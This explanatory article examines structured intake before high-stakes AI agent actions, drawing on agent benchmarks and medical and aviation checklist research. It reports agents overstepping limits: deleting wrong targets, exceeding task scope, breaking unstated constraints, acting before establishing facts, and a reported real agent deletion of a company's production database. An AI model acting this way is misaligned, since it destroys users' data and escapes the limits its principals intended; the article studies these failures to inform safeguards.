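# Structured intake before high-stakes action by AI agents

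## What structured intake is

Structured intake means establishing a fixed set of facts, each with its source, before taking a given kind of high-stakes action. In medicine, for example, a doctor finds out which drugs a patient takes, and which have caused an allergic reaction, before writing a prescription, even if nothing about the patient suggests a problem. AI systems that can delete files, move money or prescribe drugs face a similar situation, because the people who instruct them often leave out something that matters. It is an open question whether developers and employers should make such systems complete an intake first, and before which actions.

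### Agents, harnesses and consequential actions

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools, for instance by running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. An agent works in a loop. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe how the model proposes a command, an edit or a request to another program, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Each proposal is a tool call.

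The software surrounding the model is called the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where the system stores its state and when the work may stop. An update to the harness can therefore change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out. The harness matters for intake because information in a company database cannot affect what the model proposes unless it reaches the model's context, and because the harness can hold back a tool call even if the model has decided to make it.

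A consequential action is a tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as a deletion, a payment or a prescription. Listing the files in a folder doesn't count. Many consequential actions are harmless. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and emails to customers counted as irreversible, so the calls in that 0.8% were not necessarily harmful. Engineers use the term blast radius for how far the effects of a mistaken action reach and how hard they are to undo.

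### An instruction that leaves something out

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to "clear out the old staging volume". A volume is a block of storage that a server can use like a disk. Staging is a copy of a system where a company tests changes before releasing them to production, the live system that customers use. The agent finds two volumes with "staging" in the name. One of them may also hold production billing records that a colleague put there some months ago when they needed space. The engineer does not mention this and may not know it.

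The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it and the available context do not settle what action to take, on what, or within what limits. "Clear out" could mean deleting the files or deleting the volume itself. "Old" could describe either volume. Ji and colleagues build their tests of programming agents from phrases like these ("the old one", "the stale config"). They take their account of what an agent must know from a US access-control standard, which requires a system to consider the action, the object and the environment in which the action takes place. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goal, context and constraints, and distinguishes ambiguous information from missing information.

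That last distinction matters in the staging case. "Old" is ambiguous, and an agent that sees two candidate volumes has a reason to stop. But nothing in the instruction or the volume's name points to the billing records, so the agent would have to look for them without any cue that they exist. Deleting the files before finding out would be a premature action, meaning a consequential action taken before establishing the facts it depends on. The scenario is invented, but in 2026 an agent working on a staging task reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms rely on.

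### What a clinician establishes before prescribing

Under the British Pharmacological Society's *Ten Principles of Good Prescribing*, prescribers should obtain an accurate list of current and recent medicines, including those bought over the counter, and a history of adverse reactions and allergies. They should also consider age, pregnancy and impaired kidney, liver or heart function. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, makes much of this a duty in *Deciding if it is safe to propose, prescribe or provide medicines*. A doctor must have or take an adequate history, consider whether the information is sufficient and reliable, and ask for anything still needed before going ahead.

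Each item is on the list because a drug that suits the complaint can be wrong for the patient. When the kidneys work poorly, they clear some drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose builds up. Some common painkillers are unsafe in pregnancy. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* describes an incident in which a doctor prescribed a psychiatric drug without knowing that the patient took flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that interacts with it.

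An intake has to include looking things up as well as asking people, because the needed fact is often already on file. Koike, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, studied a year of queries that pharmacists at a Japanese university hospital raised with prescribers. Of 9,774 queries, 3,372 involved patient information that the hospital's computer system already held, most often a laboratory result, and most commonly one for kidney function. Of these, 1,352 led to a correction. That is about one for every 2,800 of the some 3.8 million prescriptions, so such errors were rare, or at least rarely caught. But both the doctor and the automatic checks had missed them. The system raised alerts for registered allergies and drug interactions, but doctors had to open separate pages to see a patient's weight or test results.

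Competent doctors know what belongs on the list, but they still benefit from a fixed one. *Checklists*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), distinguishes slips, which are lapses in tasks people perform on autopilot, from mistakes, which are failures of planning or problem-solving. Most errors in health care are slips, according to the agency, and knowledge does not prevent them. A list helps because staff are expected to follow every step for every patient.

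That argument applies only partly to agents, since a language model does not get tired or called away to another ward. A better reason for agents to use structured intake is that it is hard to notice what information one is missing. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) observes that patients give incomplete accounts of their symptoms. Clinicians learn fixed schemes to make up for this, such as SAMPLE, which stands for symptoms, allergies, medication, past history, last intake and events. A clinician following SAMPLE asks about allergies whether or not anybody thought they were relevant. A written list also lets a second person check the work.

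AHRQ acknowledges that lists may suit diagnosis poorly, because it calls for active thought, and that they depend on agreement about the required steps. Prescribers agree on many of those steps, but engineers may agree less about what to establish before emptying a storage volume.

A fixed list also needs a way to record that nobody could find the answer. *Drug allergy* (2014), a guideline from NICE, which advises England's health service on good practice, has clinicians record a patient's status as one of three values: "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". A blank field could mean that the patient has no allergies, that the patient was unconscious, or that the doctor forgot to ask. People who cannot get an answer also tend to use whatever value is available. A junior doctor interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* said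 that some patients know they take bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not how much, and that their doctors prescribe the computer system's default dose.

### An intake record for the staging volume

An intake item is one fact on the list, and "unknown" is a legitimate value for it. A few minutes after the engineer's instruction, the agent's record might look like this:

| Item | Value | Source | Time |
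| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation intended | Delete the files, keep the volume | Engineer's reply | 14:02 |
| Exact target | staging-02 | Engineer's choice from the list of volumes | 14:02 |
| Environment label | Staging | Tag on the volume | 14:03 |
| Systems using the volume | A staging web server and a production billing job | Cloud provider's list of active connections | 14:04 |
| Production data on the volume | Unknown | Billing team, no reply yet | 14:06 |
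| Latest backup | Three days old, in a separate account | Backup log | 14:07 |

The engineer supplied two of the values and the agent looked up three others. The source column lets a reviewer tell a checked fact from an inference. The tag does read "staging", but the production billing job in the next row shows that the tag is a poor basis for concluding that the volume holds only test files. The time column matters because facts can become outdated. For example, another production job could start using the volume at three o'clock.

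The "unknown" in the fifth row gives the agent a specific gap to address before it deletes anything. It can wait, try another source, or hand the decision to a person along with the record. An intake's value depends on its items. Without that row, every item would have an answer, and an agent could complete the intake correctly and still destroy the billing records.

A required intake is one that the agent may not choose to skip. Telling the model to complete the intake is a weak way to enforce it, because the model may not follow the instruction. A precondition gate is firmer, because it is code that blocks a tool call until stated conditions are met. Here the gate would block the deletion while the production-data item remained open.

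### How intake differs from questions, approvals and permissions

Agents already have several safeguards that resemble intake. The closest is the clarifying question, such as "Do you mean staging-01 or staging-02?", which an agent asks a person when it judges that something is missing or unclear. An intake can produce the same question, but the list prompts it rather than the agent's own doubt. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped work on its own, it found that 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The company cautioned that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

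An approval prompt comes later, after the agent has chosen an action, and asks a person to allow or refuse it: "Delete all files on staging-02? Yes or no." *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that run everyday apps, illustrates the contrast with a shopping errand. An agent told to return a shirt finds that the user bought several, so it has to ask which one. Later it knows what to buy, but the price has gone up, so it should get the user's consent. Software doesn't always separate the two kinds of request. Anthropic's toolkit for developers handles both with a single function.

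An approval prompt is weak because the person answering may see the proposed action but none of the facts behind it. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. This could mean that the proposals are nearly always sensible or that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic itself refers to approval fatigue. In the staging case, even careful reading might not help, since the engineer who asked for the deletion has no reason to refuse it.

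Access permissions are standing rules about what an agent may do, such as "This agent may delete files on staging volumes." In Claude Code, these rules allow a tool, deny it or require the user's approval. Anthropic stresses that the software, not the model, enforces them, so nothing in the instructions can loosen them. An intake would need the same kind of enforcement to be binding. But these permissions don't depend on the circumstances of a particular action. The rule allows the agent to delete files on staging-02 whether or not the billing records are there.

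### Three positions on when to require it

The strictest policy is to require an intake before every consequential action. A rough precedent in medicine is NICE's instruction to clinicians to check allergy status, and confirm it with the patient, before prescribing, dispensing or administering any drug. Nobody then has to guess in advance which patient will be the exception. The objection is that an agent may make hundreds of small changes in an afternoon, and an intake before each one invites over-asking, which means asking when the answer would not change the action or when the agent could have looked it up.

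A narrower policy requires an intake only for a defined class of actions, such as deletions of stored data, payments above a set sum, and prescriptions. Some harnesses already single out certain actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine tool calls run without a prompt, while a classifier, a program that sorts the calls, blocks anything Anthropic would class as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This is not intake, because the classifier does not collect missing facts. Huang and colleagues come closer when they advise harness developers to support targeted clarification before actions that depend on unresolved requirements. The policy's effect depends heavily on how the class is defined. A rule for "changes to production systems" would miss the staging volume, because everyone involved believes it is a staging system. Widening the rule to "any deletion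 of stored data" would cover the volume, but would also require an intake for every temporary file the agent deletes.

The remaining policy is to require nothing and leave the matter to the agent's judgement. The argument for it is based on the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out if the agent learns a given fact first. This value varies from one occasion to the next, and an agent with the details in front of it may judge it better than whoever wrote a list months earlier. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some ability to recognise its own uncertainty. However, Ji and colleagues warn that as users switch off confirmations, the agent's judgement becomes the only check between an instruction and an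 irreversible effect. In the staging case, the agent has little information on which to base that judgement unless it thinks to ask what else uses the volume. Experiments can measure how often agents notice such gaps without a list.

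## How missing context makes agents fail

Researchers test how agents handle missing information by giving them tasks with something left out, usually in a simulated workplace where mistakes harm nobody. The test closest to the staging volume case is UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues built and released in July 2026. It covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

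### Vague instructions and wrong targets

Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared or production one. The most precise wordings give the full name of a single object, while the least precise could refer to several, as "old" does in the staging example. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the wording.

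The agents worked in sealed-off environments with nobody to confirm their commands. A program compared the environment before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent changed the intended object and did nothing more. The agent crossed a boundary if it changed a wrong object or went further than the task required, for instance by running an overly broad command.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. In the runs where the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 55.8 to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract misleadingly presents this as a share of all runs, but agents often ended a run without changing anything. Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%.

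The table below pools the five combinations. Each cell goes from the clearest wording to the vaguest, except in the last row, which goes from contained systems to shared ones.

| What the wording varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

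Uncertainty about the target caused by far the most damage. At the vaguest level, agents still acted in most runs, and they changed a wrong object in three quarters of those runs. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and acted without confirming it. They handled vague wording about the action better, as long as the target was unique.

Agents were almost as ready to act on shared and production systems as on contained ones. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. An agent facing a large blast radius can tell that a mistake would do serious damage, but this doesn't identify any particular missing fact to ask for.

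The agents' questions fit this account, since they asked more often as the target became vaguer. But Claude Code running Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and 47.1% on shared ones, a small difference given the stakes. As the intended action became vaguer, its rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level, where Ji and colleagues think it had nothing concrete left to ask.

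The experiment did not directly test this interpretation of the pattern. If it is correct, telling agents to be careful around production systems will help less than giving them specific things to find out, such as which other systems use a volume.

How often agents exceeded the scope of the task depended heavily on the kind of system, but little on whether it was described as shared. They did so in 14.4 to 37.6% of runs on systems such as code repositories, build files and stored packages, 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring. Changes in the last two groups go through shared configuration, such as routing rules or alert settings, so a change meant for one target easily affects others.

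The models were Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, all of them small or older. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs and asked in 1.7%, and it had both the most safe successes and the most boundary violations, whereas Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

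### Which facts matter, and what asking recovers

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when somebody answers an agent's questions, which UnderSpecBench cannot show. The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, started from tasks that agents could at least partly complete with full instructions. They deleted one or two pieces of information from each task and ran agents on the altered tasks, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. This user was another language model, which held the deleted information and answered only questions about it. The final set has 285 altered tasks, drawn from three existing tests.

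Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds. The table gives their examples of each kind, along with Claude Opus 4.5's results on 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of using many different tools. Success means completing the task in at least one of three attempts. With full instructions, Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task.

| What is missing | Illustration | Success without asking | Success when able to ask |
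| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal: what to produce | "Write the summary" (of what, and for whom?) | 42% | 73% |
| Constraint: rules, limits and methods | "List top customers" (by revenue or by number of orders?) | 37% | 78% |
| Input: which data, file or system | "Use the latest dataset" (which one?) | 41% | 84% |
| Context: background knowledge | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) | 92% | 92% |

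When a task was missing its goal, a constraint or an input, Opus 4.5 succeeded less than half as often, and asking for the missing information recovered between half and three quarters of the loss. Context, which here means only background such as jargon and business rules, seems to matter much less. However, only about a dozen of the 100 tasks lacked it, and the evidence from the other models is similarly thin.

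Asking helped less on other tasks. Averaged over the models, missing context cut success on the MCP-Atlas tasks from 96% to 44%, and asking raised it to 73%. On office tasks in a simulated software company, success fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. On repairs to real software, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%.

One reason is that many agents did not ask. On the software repairs, three of the four models asked in 12% of runs or fewer and gained little or nothing. The fourth, GPT-5.2, asked in 81% of runs and raised its score from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with full instructions. In *HiL Bench*, models that solved 75 to 89% of tasks with full information solved only 4 to 24% when they had to judge when to ask. But asking often did not guarantee success. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and gained 6.5 percentage points.

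*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted faults such as missing details and false assumptions in users' requests, and agents' performance dropped by about 40%. Being able to ask questions helped agents in systems they could inspect, such as a database, but hurt them when they worked through outside services whose workings they could not see. Bao and colleagues attribute the harm to an overload of text. In 70% of cases involving high-risk actions, the agents went ahead without first asking for clarification.

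"Missing constraint" can mean two things. In LHAW, the constraint is mostly a detail of the work, such as a threshold or a sorting rule, and the result is wrong without it. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues use the word for limits on which actions the agent may take, which data it may open and what it must leave intact. An agent can break such a limit and still finish the job.

Huang and colleagues gave agents 48 tasks, either with full instructions or with the goal, context or constraints made vague or left out. They made 20,160 runs using newer models than LHAW did, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of the tasks, nearly always within the intended limits. Without the goal, completion fell to 13.8%. Without the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, but none of those runs stayed within the limits.

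The 0% success rate is partly due to the study's design, which scored agents on rules that nobody had told them. A more informative result is how little the agents' own questions would have helped. Nobody answered questions during these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the outcome wherever an agent had asked something. They substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. On that estimate, asking would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them.

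A likely reason is that an agent soon gets stuck without a goal, but nothing stops it when a prohibition is missing. For example, nobody told the agent to leave the billing records on the staging volume alone, so the deletion would run smoothly.

The two studies disagree on whether leaving a fact out is worse than stating it vaguely. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing. Pu and colleagues found the reverse in a smaller comparison, which tested one model on the office tasks. Agents succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when a detail was deleted and on 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague phrase. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" makes a confident wrong guess more likely, while a plain gap is easier to notice. The answer may depend on whether the agent can see that something is missing, which it usually can't when a prohibition has been deleted.

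### Acting before checking

An agent can often look up the missing fact without asking anyone. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tests whether agents do so before they act. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six fields, including 144 in legal and financial operations, 109 in engineering and 98 in healthcare. In one example, a company asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge. The agent should first find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund.

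The researchers listed the facts that each action required but did not show the agents the list, so SafeActBench tests the policy of leaving the checks to the agent's judgement.

Lin and colleagues score the runs with an "evidence ledger." As the agent works, the scoring program records each fact the agent obtains, its source and the object it describes. When the agent tries to act, the program checks whether the ledger already contains every required fact. Reading an amount of $49.99 on one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two match. Outdated readings don't count either. An agent that issues the right refund by luck therefore still fails. The ledger resembles the source and time columns in the record for the staging volume, except that only the examiner sees it.

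Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. In cases that called for a single action, the attempt was premature in 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs in which an agent tried to act. The rate was 38.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so the problem is not limited to small or old models. When agents established the facts first, nine of the ten model-harness combinations succeeded 93 to 100% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83.3% of the time.

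These figures suggest that agents fail at checking far more than at carrying out the action. They do not prove that forcing an agent to check would bring its success rate close to 100%, because the cases where agents checked fully may have been easier. A premature action is also not necessarily harmful. The results depend on the researchers' view of which facts were necessary, although two annotators agreed on 93% of these judgements in a sample of 120 cases.

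Agents also made the opposite mistake. In 175 cases, they should have investigated and then taken no action, but in 21.7 to 62.9% of these they stopped before finishing the investigation. This did no damage, but they had not established why the action would have been wrong.

In a further test, Lin and colleagues gave agents all the evidence for 100 of the single-action cases, along with a proposed action, and asked only whether the action was permitted. The agents were right 95 to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and act for themselves, they succeeded in 28 to 52% of the same cases. The comparison covered only DeepSeek and GLM models. All the proposed actions were valid, but the agents also rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate test.

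A more balanced follow-up mixed valid, faulty and unsupported proposals, and showed agents the proposal in both versions of the test. The gap shrank to about five percentage points for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' harnesses, and one GLM combination did better when it had to look things up. Agents still had to find the evidence in one version, so that need cannot by itself explain the earlier, larger gap. Perhaps agents make checks when asked to assess a particular action that they don't make when asked to get a job done. The follow-up was also easier to pass because agents did not have to devise the action and were scored only on their decision.

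### When the decisive record cannot be found

Lin and colleagues also tested what agents do when they cannot establish a fact, using 43 single-action cases and three models, each running in its maker's harness. They made one decisive record unavailable but left the task unchanged. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that would normally return the record. The agents therefore almost always looked for the record, but this does not prove that they noticed it was missing before they acted.

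The researchers then changed what the agent was told, with the record still missing. The table shows in how many of the 43 cases each agent went ahead.

| What the agent was given | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool results, gathered together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
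| A claim by the requester that the record had been checked and was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The written warning had no clear effect. Gathering the results together seemed to help somewhat, although the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen. Surprisingly, the requester's claim in the last row made all three agents much less likely to act. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with what they find than to an absence of evidence.

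The claim's mention of the missing record may also matter, since, unlike a general warning, it gives the agent something specific to compare with its own search. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and an agent that held back may not have done so for the right reason. Still, the result fits what Ji and colleagues found about danger and questions. If naming the fact makes the difference, a list of specific items should work better than an instruction to be careful.

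Lin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with software that structures the search for evidence. In one version, the agent had to write down open questions whose answers could change its action, look up the answers in small batches, and cite its evidence when it submitted the action. The software checked that the submission had the required form and that the cited results existed, but not whether the evidence was sufficient.

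For single actions, this helped three of the four models tested on the full set of cases. Success rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen, and from 60.3% to 66.4% for Opus 5, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% for GLM. On branching tasks with several actions, it hurt the two strongest models. Opus 5 dropped from 65.9% to 39.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.4% to 32.6%. This may be because agents had to submit the whole plan before seeing the result of any action.

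Another version collected much of the evidence automatically. It improved the overall score of all ten combinations, but seven of them improved by one percentage point or less.

Neither version had a fixed list or a gate, so this did not test required intake. But the results suggest that extra structure can interfere with long tasks, and that its benefit depends on the model.

### Rates in real use

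These percentages come from tests that deliberately include many incomplete instructions, so they are not accident rates. UnderSpecBench has equal numbers of prompts at each level by design, which means three quarters of them leave the target less than certain. In LHAW, every altered task lacks something. The experiments don't measure how often the instructions people give at work lack a fact that matters. An accident also requires that the agent fails to notice the gap and that no person or safeguard catches the mistake. The experiments mainly test whether the agent notices. Incidents like the one at PocketOS show that all of this can happen together, but not how often.

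Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they would be at work. Ji and colleagues switched off all confirmations, and they point out that a real operator would have colleagues, records and habits to draw on when an instruction is unclear. They also counted only one action per task as correct, so a sensible alternative can be scored as a failure.

Other features of the simulations make agents look better than they would in real use. The simulated user in LHAW always knows the missing fact and replies at once. The engineer in the staging example may not know it, so the agent could get an honest answer and still delete the billing records. Real systems also have undocumented connections, whereas the only facts that matter in a simulation are those its designers thought of.

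Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the overall rates, because the same agent faces the same task with and without a given fact. These comparisons may still become outdated quickly, since the models in LHAW are from late 2025 and the most recent ones in SafeActBench and AM-Bench, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, already have successors. The closest evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra concerns a different kind of missing fact, that an earlier step in the agent's work had failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that ten programming agents, including these two, completed on average 51% of 20-step projects when nobody told them about the failure, and 59% when a single message told them and they had one chance to repair it.

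## What checklists have achieved in medicine and aviation

The experiments on agents did not include a fixed list that the agent had to complete, but people have worked with such lists for decades. Aviation adopted them after a crash in 1935, when two expert pilots took off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still. According to *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, Boeing then wrote a series of checklists for its pilots, and regulators later made them compulsory. Checklists spread in aviation more because of accidents like this one than because of controlled trials, so aviation offers no good estimate of how much a list helps. Medicine has tried to measure this, with mixed results.

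### Forms for abdominal pain

The closest medical match to structured intake is a paper form for patients with sudden abdominal pain. In British hospitals in the 1980s, a junior doctor usually saw these patients first. The cause could be appendicitis, which needs surgery within hours, or something that would pass by itself. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested a diagnostic aid for these doctors at eight hospitals. The doctor recorded the patient's history and examination findings on the form. A small computer then compared the answers with data on 6,000 earlier patients and calculated the probability of each diagnosis.

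The study covered 4,075 patients before the system was introduced and 12,662 afterwards. The share of patients whose first doctor's diagnosis matched the diagnosis at discharge rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery roughly halved, as did the number of operations that found nothing to treat. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

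At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups to find out which part of the package helped. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and to 64.8% with the form and the computer, so the form alone produced 11 of the 19 percentage points gained. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged 68% or more.

Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a critical review of this research, went further, crediting much of the benefit to structured data collection, some to feedback and none to the computer's advice. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton reported a separate test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48 to 59% of cases and an improved one in 56 to 62%, while the clinicians were right in 65%. But a program less accurate than the average clinician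 could still help a beginner, and the junior doctors in the English study started at 46%. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, studied another 12,506 patients and found that the form worked better with the computer's advice than without it. A computer-based teaching course did at least as well as the live advice, so much of the computer's contribution may have been training.

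The evidence for the form has several weaknesses. Adams and colleagues compared one period with another and do not report assigning doctors to the groups at random. Doctors who know that someone is checking their diagnoses may take more care, whatever form they use. The researchers also counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients with no initial diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from doctors committing to an answer. The researchers did not measure whether the form led doctors to collect facts they would otherwise have missed, or only to think harder about facts they already had.

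Doctors also did not always use the system. They completed the form for 77% of the patients who should have had one, and 30% of users who answered a survey said the system took too long when they were busy. Health authorities in north-west England introduced it in seven districts in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely a year later (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*).

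### The surgical checklist

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist for surgery, published in 2008. The operating team goes through 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Only some of the items are intake questions, which establish facts such as whether the patient has a known allergy or is likely to lose much blood. Others confirm that somebody has done a task, such as giving antibiotics, or have the team members introduce themselves.

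Three large studies reached different results:

| Setting | Comparison | Complications | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Before and after | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Two hospitals in Norway | Random order of introduction | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The studies defined complications differently, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.

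*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the source of the eight-country figures. It covers 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. Results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At a hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. Most of the improvement there was in wound infections, which antibiotics prevent. At a hospital in a richer country, staff were already taking all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and this did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which could be due to better communication or to something unrelated to the checklist.

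Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that people may perform better because they know they are being studied. They found that having a researcher in the room made no difference to the result, but the staff knew about the project either way.

Ontario's government pressed every hospital to adopt a surgical checklist and to publish how often staff used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. The study was large enough to make a reduction in complications of more than about 10% unlikely, but it could not rule out a fall in deaths of as much as a fifth.

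Surgery in Ontario was already safer than in many of the eight hospitals, which left less to improve. Each of the eight hospitals also introduced the checklist with a local leader, staff training and information about its own weak points, which a mandate does not provide by itself. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but these reports show little about how carefully teams went through it.

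The Norwegian trial has the strongest design of the three. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the list in five surgical specialties one after another, in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Because some specialties have the list while others do not yet, researchers can separate its effect from a general improvement over time. Patients also went home almost a day sooner after the list was introduced. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and the figure in the table covers only operations in which the team completed the whole list.

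Randomizing the order of only five specialties gives limited protection against chance differences. Orthopaedic operations, which cause far fewer complications than heart surgery, rose from 33% to 55% of the total after the checklist was introduced. After adjusting for this and for patients' health, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist.

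Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not settled whether the surgical checklist itself reduces deaths and complications. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses. All three linked the checklist to about a quarter fewer deaths and between a quarter and nearly half fewer complications. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and hospitals that use the checklist conscientiously may also be better in other ways. González Mariño rated confidence in all three meta-analyses as "critically low". De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found only two randomised trials among 25 studies and chose not to combine the results.

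Together, the studies make it likely that the surgical checklist prevents complications when staff introduce it with care. They are much weaker evidence that requiring the checklist is enough to prevent them.

### Catheters, crises and childbirth

A programme in Michigan is often cited as proof that a short checklist can prevent infections. Doctors in intensive care insert tubes called central venous catheters into large veins, and bacteria can enter the blood along them. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how the programme asked staff to follow five steps, including washing their hands, cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Across 103 intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use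 within 18 months.

The list was one part of the programme. Hospitals also put the supplies on a single cart, gave staff regular figures on infections, and had colleagues stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The programme had no comparison group. Infections also fell when England later ran a similar programme, but Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *Matching Michigan*, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections.

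Simulations give clearer evidence of the checklist's own effect. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team handled some emergencies with a checklist and others from memory, assigned at random. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklist and 23% without it. Because the same teams worked under both conditions, differences in skill cannot explain the gap. The trial involved no real patients, and it did not measure whether taking more of the steps would have improved survival.

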